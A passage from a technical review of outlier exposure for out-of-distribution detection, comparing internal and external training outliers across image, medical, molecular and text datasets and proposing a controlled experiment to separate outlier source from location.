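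For unseen classes, the choice of outliers alone made little difference, but adding feature inliers to pixel outliers raised the average from 59.9% to 86.5%. Part of this gain could come from differences in the corruptions, since the pixel outliers in the comparison row follow an earlier method and may not be identical. Still, a gain this large suggests that the examples a network learns to accept can matter as much as those it learns to reject.

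For skin lesions, the new method did less well on the nearest outliers than its average suggests. Its average AUROC on unseen classes was 83.1%, compared with 72.3% for VOS, but that includes photographs of healthy skin. On the held-out lesion types alone, the new method scored 74.0% and VOS 75.0%. On held-out types of bowel tissue, however, the new method scored 94.1% and VOS 84.2%.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested only outliers that were internal by source, because suitable external collections are hard to assemble in medicine. Moving these outliers further away greatly improved far-OOD detection, so a method doesn't need external data to cover distant inputs.

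### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the aim is often to classify an input correctly rather than flag it, and outlier exposure (OE) can interfere with this. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a network trained with external outliers, photographs from 597 other ImageNet classes, lost over 10% of its accuracy on shifted images. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell, and it got no better at detecting handwritten digits, which look very different from those photographs.

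Flattening a prediction doesn't by itself change which class comes first. Suppose a blurry photograph of a dog would normally get the prediction (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with "dog" first, and the network has learned that such an image is ID with probability $q = 0.1$. The ideal OE output is then

$$0.1 \times (0.7,\ 0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1) + \frac{0.9}{4} = (0.295,\ 0.235,\ 0.235,\ 0.235)$$

"Dog" is still the top class, but its lead has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.06, so a much smaller error in the network's output can produce the wrong label. Training on outliers may also weaken the features the network needs to recognise a blurry dog. Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

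Internal outliers could carry the same risk, depending on where they fall. If all the training photographs come from one camera, their colour balance hardly varies. If the features represent colour balance, it may be one of the low-variance directions along which GCOS places its outliers. The network would then learn to reject photographs with a new camera's colour balance.

Two of the tests above suggest that this can happen. In GCOS's test on coloured digits, the outliers are the same ten digits in swapped colours. Karzanov and Detyniecki count them as near-OOD, but for someone who wants to read digits this is covariate shift, because a red 3 is still a 3. Training on internal outliers raised the AUROC for flagging them from 85.6% to a five-run average of 92.9%. Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from four hospitals and treated images from a fifth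 as OOD. Their method improved AUROC by about 7% to 35% over the alternatives. They present this as a success, and it is one if the aim is to notice a new hospital. But tumours in the fifth hospital's images are still tumours, and a doctor may prefer that the classifier identify them correctly rather than flag the images as OOD.

Both results measure how well the detector flags shifted inputs, while Li and colleagues measured how often the classifier labels them correctly. A detector can flag an image that the classifier would still label correctly, so these results don't establish that internal outliers reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish this either, because its outliers are external. Repeating that comparison with the same network and shifted images, and adding versions of the network trained on internal outliers, some made as features and some as images, could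 settle the question.

Feature outliers and corrupted images might well give different results. Feature outliers enter near the end of the network, so they don't directly train the earlier layers to treat blur or unusual colours as a sign of an outlier, while corrupted images pass through every layer. AugMix was designed to make classifiers robust, and in its mild form it produces valid ID examples, but Narayanaswamy and colleagues use it at high severity as one of their corruptions for making outliers. Whether the network learns to accept or reject such a change therefore depends on the image's label and the chosen severity.

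### Why graphs and text seem to disagree

In the HGOE ablation, He and colleagues tested each kind of outlier alone on two dataset pairs, and external outliers did better than internal ones on both, by at most 1.2 points of AUROC. In the CLINC150 ablation, internal outliers did better by up to 51 points of F1. The results may differ because graphs and sentences are different kinds of data, but a simpler explanation is that the external outliers were closer to the ID data in one case than in the other. The external outliers for molecules were largely other molecules, which came from a different source but were still close to the ID data. The external outliers for requests to a dialogue system were mostly questions and reviews from other sources, while most of the test outliers were requests in the same style as the ID data.

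Results within a single type of data support the second explanation. In Hu and Khan's experiments, also on text, the test outliers came from other datasets, and external outliers beat internal ones for two of the three classifiers. On images, ImageNet outliers worked as well as adaptive ones for CIFAR-10, which resembles some of ImageNet's pictures, but much worse for head scans, which don't resemble any. If the type of data decided the ranking, the ranking shouldn't change within text or within images.

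Some evidence also suggests that the location of outliers doesn't fully explain how well they work. ImageNet photographs look nothing like handwritten digits, but using them as outliers still gave an AUROC of 90.0% on the digits. Poor construction may also explain why HGOE's internal outliers did worse than external ones, as the larger gains from PGOS suggest.

The two ablations also use different measures, which probably exaggerates the contrast. A theorem by Mirzaei and colleagues shows why the choice of training outliers matters. Suppose ID inputs are numbers drawn from a Gaussian centred at 0 and test outliers from one centred at 3, both with variance 1. If the training outliers are also centred at 3, the best classifier puts its boundary at 1.5, wrongly flags 6.7% of ID inputs and misses 6.7% of test outliers. If the training outliers are centred at 6, the boundary moves to 3, and the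 classifier misses half of the test outliers.

AUROC is 98.3% in both cases because larger numbers still get higher outlier scores. Distant outliers in the right direction can therefore ruin decisions made at a fixed boundary without changing the ranking. Zhan and colleagues measured fixed decisions, while He and colleagues reported AUROC, which a badly placed boundary can't lower. An AUROC for the text classifier might have shown a much smaller gap.

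Training outliers in the wrong direction damage the ranking. A detector trained on outliers centred at 3 or 6 has an AUROC of 1.7% when the test outliers are centred at −3. Mirzaei and colleagues show that spreading the training outliers evenly in all directions solves this problem, because the best boundary then surrounds the ID data. A distant external collection can still be useful if it is varied enough, which may be why photographs work as training outliers for digits.

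A decisive test would vary source and location independently. For a dialogue system, the training outliers could be:

| Source | Close to the ID data | Far from the ID data |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Blends of requests with different intents | Requests with most of their words scrambled |
| External | Requests to another assistant, without the known intents | Restaurant reviews |

All four sets would have to use the same network, loss and number of outliers, and be as similar in variety as possible. Because blends exist only as features, the other three sets would have to enter training as features too. The two close sets should be equally close, and the two far sets equally far, as measured by an encoder not used in the training. Each detector should then be tested separately on held-out intents and unrelated text, with AUROC reported alongside F1 and enough repeated runs to detect a difference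 of a point or two.

The test would also have to show whether training outliers help because they are close to the ID data or because they are close to the test outliers. In the molecular experiments, the external training outliers and the test outliers were both molecules from other datasets, so the training outliers may have helped because they resembled the test outliers. Using several groups of held-out intents, some close to the external requests and some not, would separate the two effects.

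If only location matters, the two close sets should perform about equally well on held-out intents, and the two far sets should perform about equally well on unrelated text. If blends did better than equally close external requests, the source would matter too. A likely reason would be that the network had learned to recognise the other assistant's style instead of its unfamiliar intents.
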